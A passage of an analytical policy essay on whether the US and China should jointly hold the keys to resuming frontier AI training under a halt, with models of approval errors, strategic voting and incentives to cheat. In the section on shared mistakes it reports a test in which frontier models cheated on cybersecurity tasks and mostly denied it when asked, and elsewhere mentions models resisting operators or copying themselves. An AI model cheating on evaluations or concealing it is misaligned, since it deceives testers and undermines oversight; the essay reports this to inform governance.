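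China's position on nuclear testing changed in the same direction. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China took part in the negotiations for a comprehensive test ban throughout and signed the treaty straight after the host country, the United States. By then it had finished its own tests, the last in July 1996. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty that September by 158 votes to 3. India voted against it, objecting, much as China had in 1963, that the treaty would stop newcomers from testing while the established powers kept their arsenals.

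This doesn't prove that Beijing would accept any exclusive group that admitted it. The privileges of the five nuclear powers rest on the UN Charter and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both of which nearly every state has joined. A two-state council would have no such basis unless its founders created one. Beijing could serve on it without obvious hypocrisy if the General Assembly had endorsed the arrangement and the council answered to a wider membership, but hardly if the two governments simply announced the council at a summit.

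The contradiction would also shrink if negotiators separated two powers that MIRI's draft combines. China and the United States could each approve frontier runs on the other's territory, which resembles ordinary arms control between rivals. A body with wider membership could decide what companies in other countries, such as Japan or Brazil, may train. China could then accept the power to approve American runs without claiming to govern those countries.

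China might still refuse out of self-interest. Kevin Werbach, a professor of law and business at the Wharton School, expects China's influence in international organisations to grow because the Trump administration dismisses global AI governance (Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). Beijing may prefer a large forum where it has many friends to a small one where Washington can veto any decision. But Werbach also thinks these organisations may lose influence, in which case China's larger role in them would matter less.

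### What middle powers could do instead

One response is to build frontier AI without either superpower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint programme for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI talent and resources. Its first author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not David Abecassis of MIRI, and his co-authors include researchers at Oxford, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a former chief scientific adviser to India's government.

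The group starts from the unequal distribution of computing power, with about 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. A country without its own frontier models can buy American or Chinese ones and risk data theft or a sudden loss of service, which the group calls dependency. It can instead limit its use of them and fall behind, which the group calls weakness. A halt would leave this choice in place, because American and Chinese companies could keep selling their existing models and nobody else could train a replacement.

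Countries in the programme would share the fixed costs. Each country pays to run a model for its own users, but training costs the same no matter how many countries use the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They think few countries could sustain this spending alone, but a group could.

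Europe already has some of the hardware for frontier training. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI processors. If they matched the H100s in the earlier examples, Jupiter could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days. The European Union also plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Under MIRI's draft, Germany would have no vote on whether to resume frontier training, even though it would own a machine capable of it.

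The plan is less persuasive on talent. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the figure includes people who left home years ago for American companies, and where they were born doesn't reliably show whether they would move back. Money is also a problem, since the group counts about €20 billion of EU commitments, while American technology companies expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. The group argues that clever methods can make up for much of the gap, as they did for DeepSeek.

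The practical case for requiring US and Chinese consent is that most frontier developers are in those two countries. A third country's frontier programme would undermine that case and add another developer that the halt would have to cover. MIRI's draft gives governments a reason to start one, because the Council may admit states with enough power or leverage over AI. A government that wanted a vote could try to qualify by developing frontier AI, which the treaty is meant to prevent. China's nuclear programme is a partial precedent. The bomb put China among the powers whose monopoly it had denounced, but the programme wasn't a response to the 1963 treaty, since Foreign Minister Chen Yi had said in 1958 that China would make atomic bombs.

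Some countries have another kind of leverage, because the most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands. So far this has brought less influence than one might expect. The Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands as dragged unwillingly into American export controls, and Hung distinguishes between controlling a technology and having a say in how others use it. A supplier could ask for a Council seat in exchange for its cooperation, but it would have to ask before the halt began, while the others still needed its signature.

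### The defence of two keys

Defenders of the rule compare it with the status quo, in which third states have no say. OpenAI and DeepSeek start training runs today without asking the government of Kenya. Under a two-key rule, Kenya still wouldn't have a vote, but the US and China would both have to approve the run. A Kenyan who mainly fears a reckless decision to resume would be better off, while one who mainly wants cheaper and better AI would be worse off because a halt would delay it.

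They can also argue that no wider arrangement is available. Werbach writes that the hard problems of AI oversight will require both dominant powers to take part directly. A UN body could vote to keep the halt in place, but it couldn't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without Washington's cooperation. Getting even two states to consent would be difficult, and getting a hundred to consent might be impossible. This argument strongly supports including the two powers, but it doesn't show that others must be left out. The test ban's amendment rule, for example, gave three powers a veto without giving them sole control over amendments.

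The last argument is that the two governments would share the harm. If superintelligence killed everyone, it would kill Americans and Chinese too, so neither government could approve a catastrophe that fell only on other people. This seems right for extinction, provided both governments see the danger. Most other harms would fall less evenly. A new generation of models might enrich California and Zhejiang while putting call-centre workers in Manila out of a job. It might also give the American and Chinese armed forces a decisive advantage over all others. Washington and Beijing could both approve such a training run knowing this. Shared danger is therefore a good reason to trust the two governments with human survival, but it does little to justify letting them settle unemployment or the military balance for everyone else.

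### What it would cost to let others in

Four changes would give other states more of a say: extra Council seats, a right to be consulted, a requirement that the US get its allies' consent before giving its own, and an end date for the two-power arrangement. The drawbacks of these changes depend mostly on whether each new participant gets a veto. The table extends the earlier example, in which each government has a 0.8 probability of supporting a given proposal, independently of the others.

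| Rule | Who else could block a proposal | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two keys alone | Nobody | 64% |
| Two keys and nine more members, each with a veto | Any one of the nine | 9% |
| Two keys and at least five votes from nine elected members | Any five of the nine | 63% |
| Two keys after consulting all members | Nobody | 64%, after a delay |
| Two keys and five US allies, each with a veto | Any one of the five | 21% |
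| Two keys and a majority of five US allies | Any three of the five | 60% |
| Two keys until a fixed date | Nobody until then | 64% until then |

Adding nine elected members with ordinary votes would barely reduce the chance of a proposal passing in this example, whereas giving all nine a veto would stop most proposals. This assumes the elected members are as willing to agree as the key-holders. If each had only an even chance of agreeing, the chance of passing would fall from 63% to 32%. But their votes would matter most in that case, because the key-holders would want something that much of the world opposed.

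The comprehensive test ban shows how individual vetoes can stall a treaty. It can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force thirty years after the General Assembly approved it. India is among the named states that never signed.

Seats also create a new set of excluded states. Pompidou warned Nixon that talk of a four-power directorate had made the Italians, the Dutch and others distrustful, and that smaller European nations felt towards France, Britain and West Germany much as those three felt towards the superpowers. Regular elections would help, because a country without a seat could expect one later. But they would not help the impatient government in Dhaka, because as long as resuming training requires both US and Chinese consent, Beijing or Washington could block it even if all nine elected members voted in favour.

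Negotiators could require the Council to publish its reasons and wait 60 days for comments before loosening a limit. This would add no vetoes, and exempting stricter limits would let the Council act without the wait in an emergency. If the change were for a single 23-day run on 5,000 chips, the wait would be more than twice as long as the training, so negotiators might require it only for changes that affect everyone.

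In a 1973 telegram, the American embassy in Paris called coordination with allies "time-consuming, frustrating, cumbersome" and warned that confidences might leak. Leaks would matter more here, because a serious consultation about a training run could involve discussing a company's methods or a model's dangerous abilities.

Consultation can work even when the powers are free to ignore it. In a United Nations debate after the 1963 treaty, Iraq's delegate credited eight non-aligned countries with preparing the way for it by constantly pressing the nuclear powers. Diplomats often give such credit freely, so his remark is only weak evidence that the pressure helped produce the treaty. The nuclear powers still decided its terms, and he was disappointed that it left out underground tests.

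Washington could promise not to approve resumption until Japan, Britain or the members of NATO had agreed. Western governments had a similar rule from 1949 to 1994 in CoCom, a committee that controlled exports to communist countries. Members needed one another's consent to make an exception for a sensitive sale.

This would answer Jobert's complaint, and Congress might like it because allies could restrain a president who wanted a hasty deal with Beijing. It would do little for Indonesia, India or Nigeria, which aren't American treaty allies. It would also be lopsided, because American consent would require several governments to agree, while China's only formal ally is North Korea and Beijing would have no comparable group to consult. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington was arranging extra ways to refuse.

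**An end date.** The treaty could give the two governments sole control for five years and then pass it to a larger council. Unlike Finke's proposed expiry date, this would leave the halt in force and change only who could lift it. Decisions would be as quick as under two keys until then. The danger is that the two governments, about to lose their power, might approve something in the final months that they would otherwise have delayed. The treaty would also have to describe the successor in full, because either government could keep its key by stalling any later talks about it.

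The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a test of this idea because it also gives only some states special rights. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it. The deadline gave states without nuclear weapons something to bargain with. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers accepted commitments, including one to finish negotiating a comprehensive test ban by 1996, which they did. The members also called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. That still doesn't exist, and the states that want it can no longer press for it by withholding their votes for renewal.

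## Whether two approvals give a better safety judgement than one

A government can mistakenly approve an unsafe training run or refuse a safe one. Under a two-key rule, the second government would catch some of the first one's mistaken approvals, as supporters expect, but it would also add mistaken refusals of its own.

### Two kinds of error

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes when its members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, everyone must approve a project, while in a polyarchy any one decision-maker can accept it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

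A two-key rule is a hierarchy in this sense, although neither government ranks above the other. When the danger crosses borders, national control is closer to a polyarchy, because everyone faces the risk if either government approves an unsafe run by one of its own companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that each government wrongly approves 20% of unsafe runs and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, both approve an unsafe run 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They both approve a safe run 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so requiring both approvals blocks 36% of safe runs.

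The errors may not be independent. If each government has an error rate e and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

If each government is wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the time. At least one is wrong 20% + 20% − 12% = 28% of the time.

| Rule | Unsafe runs approved (independent errors) | Safe runs refused (independent errors) | Unsafe runs approved (correlation 0.5) | Safe runs refused (correlation 0.5) |
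| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both must approve | 4% | 36% | 12% | 28% |
| One government decides | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Either may approve | 36% | 4% | 28% | 12% |

If the correlation were 1, all three rules would give the same results, because the second government would always reach the same verdict as the first.

Small error rates add up over repeated requests. Suppose each government wrongly approves 20% of requests to run unsafe training, and their errors are independent. Over ten independent requests, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if only one government decides. If both must approve, it is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, but this rises to 72% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A developer could exploit this by submitting the same project repeatedly, so the governments would need to require new evidence before reviewing it again.

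Repeated requests also limit the damage from wrongful refusals. If a laboratory can reapply six months after each refusal and get a fresh assessment, a safe project waits an average of 3.4 months when two approvals are required and 1.5 months when one is.

### When the second key is worth the delay

Let s be the chance that a proposed run is safe, before anyone assesses it. Let H be the harm from an unsafe run and D the cost of wrongly refusing a safe one. With independent errors, two keys beat one if

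(1 − s) × (0.20 − 0.04) × H > s × (0.36 − 0.20) × D

The left side is the expected harm that the second key avoids, and the right side is the expected cost of the delay it adds. Both brackets equal 0.16, so they cancel:

H / D > s / (1 − s)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces both bracketed terms to 0.08, and they cancel again. So when a government is equally likely to make either kind of error, correlation makes the second approval less important but doesn't change which rule is better.

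| Chance that a proposed run is safe | Two keys beat one if H is more than |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 × D |
| 90% | 9 × D |
| 99% | 99 × D |
| 99.9% | 999 × D |

At the $4 billion a month used in an earlier example, a six-month delay would cost the American side $24 billion. If the run had a 99% chance of being safe, the second key would be worth having only if an unsafe run would do more than about $2.4 trillion of harm. Someone who thinks an unsafe run could kill everyone would accept the second key at any prior in the table, while someone who expects at worst an expensive cyberattack might reject it at 99%.

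The formula depends on the cases where the governments disagree, because only then can requiring two approvals give a different result from requiring one. If their assessments are equally accurate, one approval and one refusal cancel out, and a reasonable person should believe what they did beforehand about whether training is safe. Requiring two approvals is better if that prior belief alone would not justify resuming training.

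Two approvals can still be too little evidence to justify a training run. If each government approves 80% of safe runs and 20% of unsafe ones, each approval multiplies the odds of safety by 4. If half of all proposed runs are unsafe, two independent approvals therefore raise the odds to 16 to 1, which leaves a 6% chance that the run is unsafe. If an unsafe run does 50 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the expected harm of going ahead is about three times the expected harm of waiting. The two governments would need better tests before either should approve.

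### Voting against one's own evidence

The analysis so far assumes that each government votes according to its own tests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why voters might not do that under a unanimity rule. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with doubts can reason that, if her vote matters, the other eleven jurors found the evidence persuasive, and so she votes to convict too. If several jurors reason like this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it appears. In the paper's model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

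Approving a training run corresponds to convicting a defendant, since both need every vote. Suppose Chinese tests of an American project come out badly. Beijing's refusal matters only if Washington approves, and Washington's approval is evidence that the run is safe. If the two countries' tests are equally reliable, the good American result cancels the bad Chinese one, and Beijing is left with the belief it held before testing. If it thought such runs were almost always safe, it would approve this one despite its own results.

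Requiring a second approval could lose most of its benefit if each government makes the best choice it can given how the other behaves, instead of following its own test results. Suppose a run has a 99% chance of being safe before testing, and approving an unsafe run does 50 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Each government then approves about 28% of the runs that its own tests count against. Together they approve 18% of unsafe runs, compared with 4% if both followed their test results and 20% if one government decided alone. They still refuse 27% of safe runs.

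With two voters, however, the problem arises only when s / (1 − s) is greater than H / D, which is also when one key is the better rule. At a 90% prior and the same ratio of harms, each government does best by following its own tests. The problem is worse with five key-holders, because a government with a bad test result would weigh it against four approvals and, at the same 90% prior, would do better to approve too. So extra vetoes on MIRI's Executive Council could make each member's approval less informative.

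Secret ballots would not help, because the juror doesn't need to see the other votes to reason this way, but discussion might. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replies to this line of work by considering communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. Under a two-consent rule, assessors could likewise compare their results before the governments voted, and a refusal would resemble a mistrial more than an acquittal, because the laboratory could apply again.

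But jurors who pool their evidence honestly mostly want the same verdict. American and Chinese officials might exaggerate their findings to influence each other, or refuse consent to gain leverage in another dispute. They might also test less carefully because they expected the other side to find any problems. If that led each government to wrongly approve 45% of unsafe runs instead of 20%, requiring both approvals would stop no more unsafe runs than relying on one careful government.

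### Who would do the assessing

Neither government has an agency that both tests frontier models expertly and has the authority to decide what happens to them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after a US executive order of June 2026, calls this an "expertise-authority gap".

The US government's most experienced testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't block a release. The June order put national security agencies in charge of a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, with CAISI's help, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The National Nuclear Security Administration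 has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration has the most direct authority. Companies must register generative AI services with it, and developers of the underlying language models must undergo security assessments. It focuses mainly on online content, data and algorithms, and its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Much of the expertise on extreme risks is in institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network set up in February 2025. The network doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do, according to Asia Society.

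The model's error rates are therefore those of the officials who sign, who may have little technical knowledge and may overrule the people who do. Politics has already affected the American testers. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations for a time. But in July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

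The two countries also look for different risks. The classified American benchmark focuses on finding and exploiting software flaws. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and it grades risks by severity. But the framework is guidance, and an official couldn't decide from it whether to approve a particular run.

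Some of this difference would be useful. Even a perfect test of hacking ability could miss a model that tends to resist its operators, and a second government with a broader list of dangers might catch it. But Chinese officials might also refuse a harmless model because of how it discussed politics, and American officials might refuse one because it would help the Chinese army. Both would count as wrongful refusals in the analytical model, whatever the officials thought of them.

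The US and Chinese governments share at least one priority. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is about how armed forces use a model, so the two governments could still disagree about whether a developer should train one.

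### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

American and Chinese assessors have so far had little official evidence in common. Neither the planned dialogue nor the incident channel is a joint assessment like the one CAISI carried out with Britain. *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that the White House has also decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Chinese officials therefore can't check how the US government defines a dangerous result.

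Access to the models is another obstacle. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system properly without access to it, but officials in Washington can easily take this as an attempt to obtain American technology. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Under a similar ban, a Chinese assessor couldn't examine even a finished American model.

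A government that can't examine a project can still refuse it, but its refusal carries little information about whether the project is safe. In the extreme case, the second government approves half of all requests at random. Wrongful approvals then fall from 20% to 10%, but wrongful refusals rise from 20% to 60%. If a run has a 90% prior chance of being safe, an unsafe run would have to do 36 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify requiring the second approval. The figure was nine when the second government was properly informed.

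Sharing evidence would make each government more accurate, but also more likely to make the same mistakes as the other. Suppose shared tests cut each government's error rate from 20% to 10% and raise the correlation between their errors from zero to 0.5. The two governments then approve 5.5% of unsafe runs instead of 4%, but refuse 14.5% of safe ones instead of 36%. This trade-off is worthwhile unless H is extremely large compared with D. The governments could keep some independence by having each team write down its verdict before seeing the other's.

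The two judgements are hardest to keep independent when the models mislead the testers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. If a model behaved like this in American and Chinese tests, two competent teams could reach the same wrong conclusion without communicating. Both teams would also miss an ability that appeared only in larger models.

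The Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on tests for extreme risks closely match Anthropic's. This may be because both measured the danger correctly, or because similar methods gave them the same blind spots. Using different methods would help to show which explanation is right.

Washington could get a second opinion domestically by requiring approval from both CAISI and the national security agencies, which would have full access to American projects and no interest in delaying them for China's benefit. But both answer to the same president. If pressure from the White House led them to approve the same unsafe runs, the second domestic approval would add little. Beijing would be much less susceptible to that pressure.

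The US government could also ask Chinese assessors for advice without giving China a veto. American officials would still get much of the information that a Chinese review would provide, and could weigh it against their own. But they could ignore the advice, and would be most likely to do so when they were under pressure to approve training. Advice is therefore a weaker safeguard than a veto in the cases where a second government would be most useful.

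### What American and Chinese experts agree on

Experts from the two countries agree on more than their governments do. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes several joint efforts. One is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West. Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing endorsed five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. A later meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception by AI systems. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Singapore Consensus on priorities for safety research.

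Leading AI figures from the US and China signed a 2023 statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Finke cites the statement as a reason to think the two governments could come to treat AI as seriously as nuclear war.

Agreement about which abilities would be unacceptable helps because the two governments could at least test for the same things. It doesn't settle how likely a particular run is to produce those abilities, or how much risk is too much. Two researchers could sign all of these statements and still disagree about whether a run had a 90% or a 99.9% chance of being safe. In the earlier table, that difference changes the answer for any harm between 9 and 999 times the loss from delay.

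The signatories are also a selected group. People who attend safety conferences are probably more worried than their colleagues, and few of them would decide whether their country consents to resuming training. Survey evidence on the wider public's views is limited. Finke finds that support for limiting AI development appears plausible in the United States and Britain, but that data is sparse for most countries.

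Officials have been further apart. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Li finds that American researchers who meet Chinese colleagues seldom work with the people who brief Congress. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more influence over policy but makes it harder for foreigners to know whether a researcher's opinion is independent.

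More modest work on vocabulary may help a joint assessment as much as the declarations do. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and have published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. With definitions like these, assessors could tell whether they disagreed about a model or were only using the same word for different things. Li notes that no mechanism exists for bringing the glossary into the US standards agency, where CAISI's testers work.

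## Whether either government would gain by breaking the bargain

A government that has agreed to a halt can break it by training a forbidden model in secret, or by expelling the inspectors and training openly. Suppose that its view of the danger stays fixed and that no third country enters the race. It has a reason to cheat if

(1 − d) × G > d × S + r × C

G is what the cheating government gains if it succeeds, such as a decisive lead in AI. d is the chance that the other government catches the cheating in time to stop it, and S is the penalty the cheating government then faces. C is the harm from a catastrophe, such as losing control of the new model, and r is how much cheating raises the chance of one.

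For illustration, let G = 100, d = 0.7, S = 50, r = 0.05 and C = 1,000. The left side is 30 and the right side is 35 + 50 = 85, so the bargain holds. Nobody has measured these quantities, and only their proportions matter. Solving for d gives the chance of detection at which cheating stops paying:

d = (G − r × C) / (G + S)

In the example, that is one in three. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

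| Change to the example | Left side | Right side | Outcome when d = 0.7 | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 85 | Bargain holds | 33% |
| Gain of 300 | 90 | 85 | Government cheats | 71% |
| No penalty | 30 | 50 | Bargain holds | 50% |
| Added risk of 1% | 30 | 45 | Bargain holds | 60% |
| Added risk of 1%, penalty of 10 | 30 | 17 | Government cheats | 82% |
| Added risk of 10% | 30 | 135 | Bargain holds | 0% |

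In the last row, the government fears its own project so much that it would keep the bargain without any inspectors.

Suspicion can raise G. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is already cheating, and puts the harm from losing the race at 400. A successful project of its own would prevent that harm, so G rises to 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 300, and the government would gain by cheating. Inspectors therefore have to deter each government from cheating and also convince it that its rival is honest.

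### The American lead

Most measurements put Chinese models between four and eight months behind American ones. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an American model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

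The gap in hacking ability has been narrower. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performing like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But NIST reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models in the joint British and American test that July.

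Two more recent figures seem to contradict each other. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. By early December, an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version, according to an article on the Chinese news site iFeng. Chinese developers may have been closer to their US rivals on familiar questions than on the long technical tasks that would be most useful to a secret project.

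The United States has a much larger advantage in computing power. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, while Plan A's scenario assumes 80% and 8% before its deal, according to Forethought. These shares are rough, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of more than 500 machines covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Spending also favours the United States. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

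These differences affect each government's chance of success as well as what it would gain. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any given month. If a Chinese project needed eight months to match existing American models, inspectors would have a 57% chance of finding it before it caught up. Copying might shorten that time, but an American project could pass the existing frontier with its first successful run, and would have more chips. The United States therefore has the better opportunity to cheat, though China may have the stronger motive, because it would otherwise remain second for as long as the halt lasted.

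### What hidden chips could train

*Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report a similar estimate by Kokotajlo, that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

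The remaining 1.5% could still do a great deal of training. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that an American national project might assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. A secret project with 1.5% of those chips would have about 400,000, which could perform 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same period. If China had a tenth as many chips, it could hide about 40,000 and perform 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 450 times the main limit in MIRI's draft.

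Using the chips would be harder than hiding them. With cooling and other equipment, 40,000 H100s need roughly 60 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes. Engineers could make the work less conspicuous by spreading it over several sites, so inspectors would probably do better to trace the chips than to search for suspicious buildings.

Plan A nevertheless estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on developers continuing to train openly with far more chips, so that the secret project can't keep up. Under MIRI's halt, the open frontier would stand still, and a secret project would only have to overtake existing models. The estimate therefore doesn't automatically apply to a two-key halt. Even for Plan A, *Additional research for Plan A* describes the modelling of secret projects as a best guess with substantial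 uncertainty, and says that team members had different intuitions.

A short project is also harder to catch in time. If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting a project each month, they have a 72% chance of finding one that lasts a year, but only a 27% chance if it lasts three months. That is below the one-in-three chance needed to deter cheating in the original example, so the government would cheat.

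*Verification for International AI Governance* is optimistic about inspections even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and finds that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements. But better algorithms could make counting chips less useful. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter asked what would keep the deal stable if each government had an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and could use it without the other knowing.

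In that case d would be close to zero, and a government would cheat whenever G > r × C. For the bargain to hold, each government would have to fear its own project enough to leave it alone, without knowing whether the other was doing the same. The commenter considered this possible but much more demanding than signing the original deal. MIRI's restrictions on research into better algorithms are meant to prevent this situation, though research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

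### Restarting from idle data centres

An open breakout could be faster than a secret project, since a government with idle data centres wouldn't have to build anything. Finke notes that developers have built a new frontier data centre in as little as four months, and that the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt centre would take 12 months. He bases his four-month notice period for leaving the treaty on these figures, so that signatories have time to respond to a newcomer.

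At the speed used in the earlier examples, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days. Engineers might first need some weeks to test the machines and prepare the training code. The other government would certainly notice if its inspectors had been sent home, but it would have little time to respond.

The time would shrink further if the world kept making chips during the halt. Forethought compares Plan A's growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that broke the deal could also use all the algorithms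 the deal had banned.

Forethought would start by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less idle hardware for a breakout, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks AI built by adding computing power is likely to be safer than AI built with cleverer software, so it isn't certain which approach is better.

### The penalty and the danger to the cheat

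Finke's agreement relies mainly on reputation for restraint. Reputation would be especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries that lack it, but he considers this uncertain. Under a two-key rule, the obvious further penalty is that the other government resumes training too. That would be a serious penalty for China, because American developers have far more chips, but a smaller one for the United States. In the table, lowering the penalty from 50 to 10 when the added risk is 1% raises the required chance of detection from 60% to 82%.

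Plan A threatens a much larger penalty, the destruction of both countries' new data centres. Kokotajlo wants this partly so that breaking the deal would return everyone to roughly where they started instead of setting off a faster race. Forethought doubts that the victim would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If China responds by destroying the data centres, each country is left with only the chips it had in storage, and the American advantage grows from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China would also lose much of its economy.

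An American president might therefore cheat, expecting China to do nothing. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would then destroy much of both economies.

Fear of the new model may do more to prevent cheating than any of these penalties. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that AI systems built under current conditions were more likely than not to turn on humans, whereas nuclear weapons seldom endanger the country that owns them. If cheating added a 50% risk of catastrophe, r × C would be 500, five times the gain, and neither government would cheat even with no chance of being caught. An official who thought the added risk was 1% would need to expect a 60% chance of detection to be deterred. The same inspections could be unnecessary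 for one government and too weak for another, and a change in either government's view of the risk could undo a stable bargain.

### Whether both sides would want Plan A

These calculations start after the governments have signed. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would have good reason to sign, because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing would see it this way. China trails by perhaps eight months in AI models but leads in fields including batteries, solar panels, rare earths, electricity and industrial robots. Its leaders might not believe that being a few months behind in one technology could ruin them, and might refuse the intrusive inspections that Plan A requires.

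Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine his case for Chinese interest in a deal, but replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one, because the side that is falling behind generally has more to gain from stopping the race. The critic accepted this point. One side is therefore likely to want a deal at any given time, but both must agree to it, and the leader would do so only if it feared the technology, expected to lose its lead, or received something in return.

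The critic also worried that a government might use Plan A's threat of destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain by destroying both countries' data centres. Chinese leaders might in turn fear an unstable American president. The alarm in an AI crisis might also come from experts who disagree with one another, whereas radar gives nuclear powers a fairly clear sign of incoming missiles.

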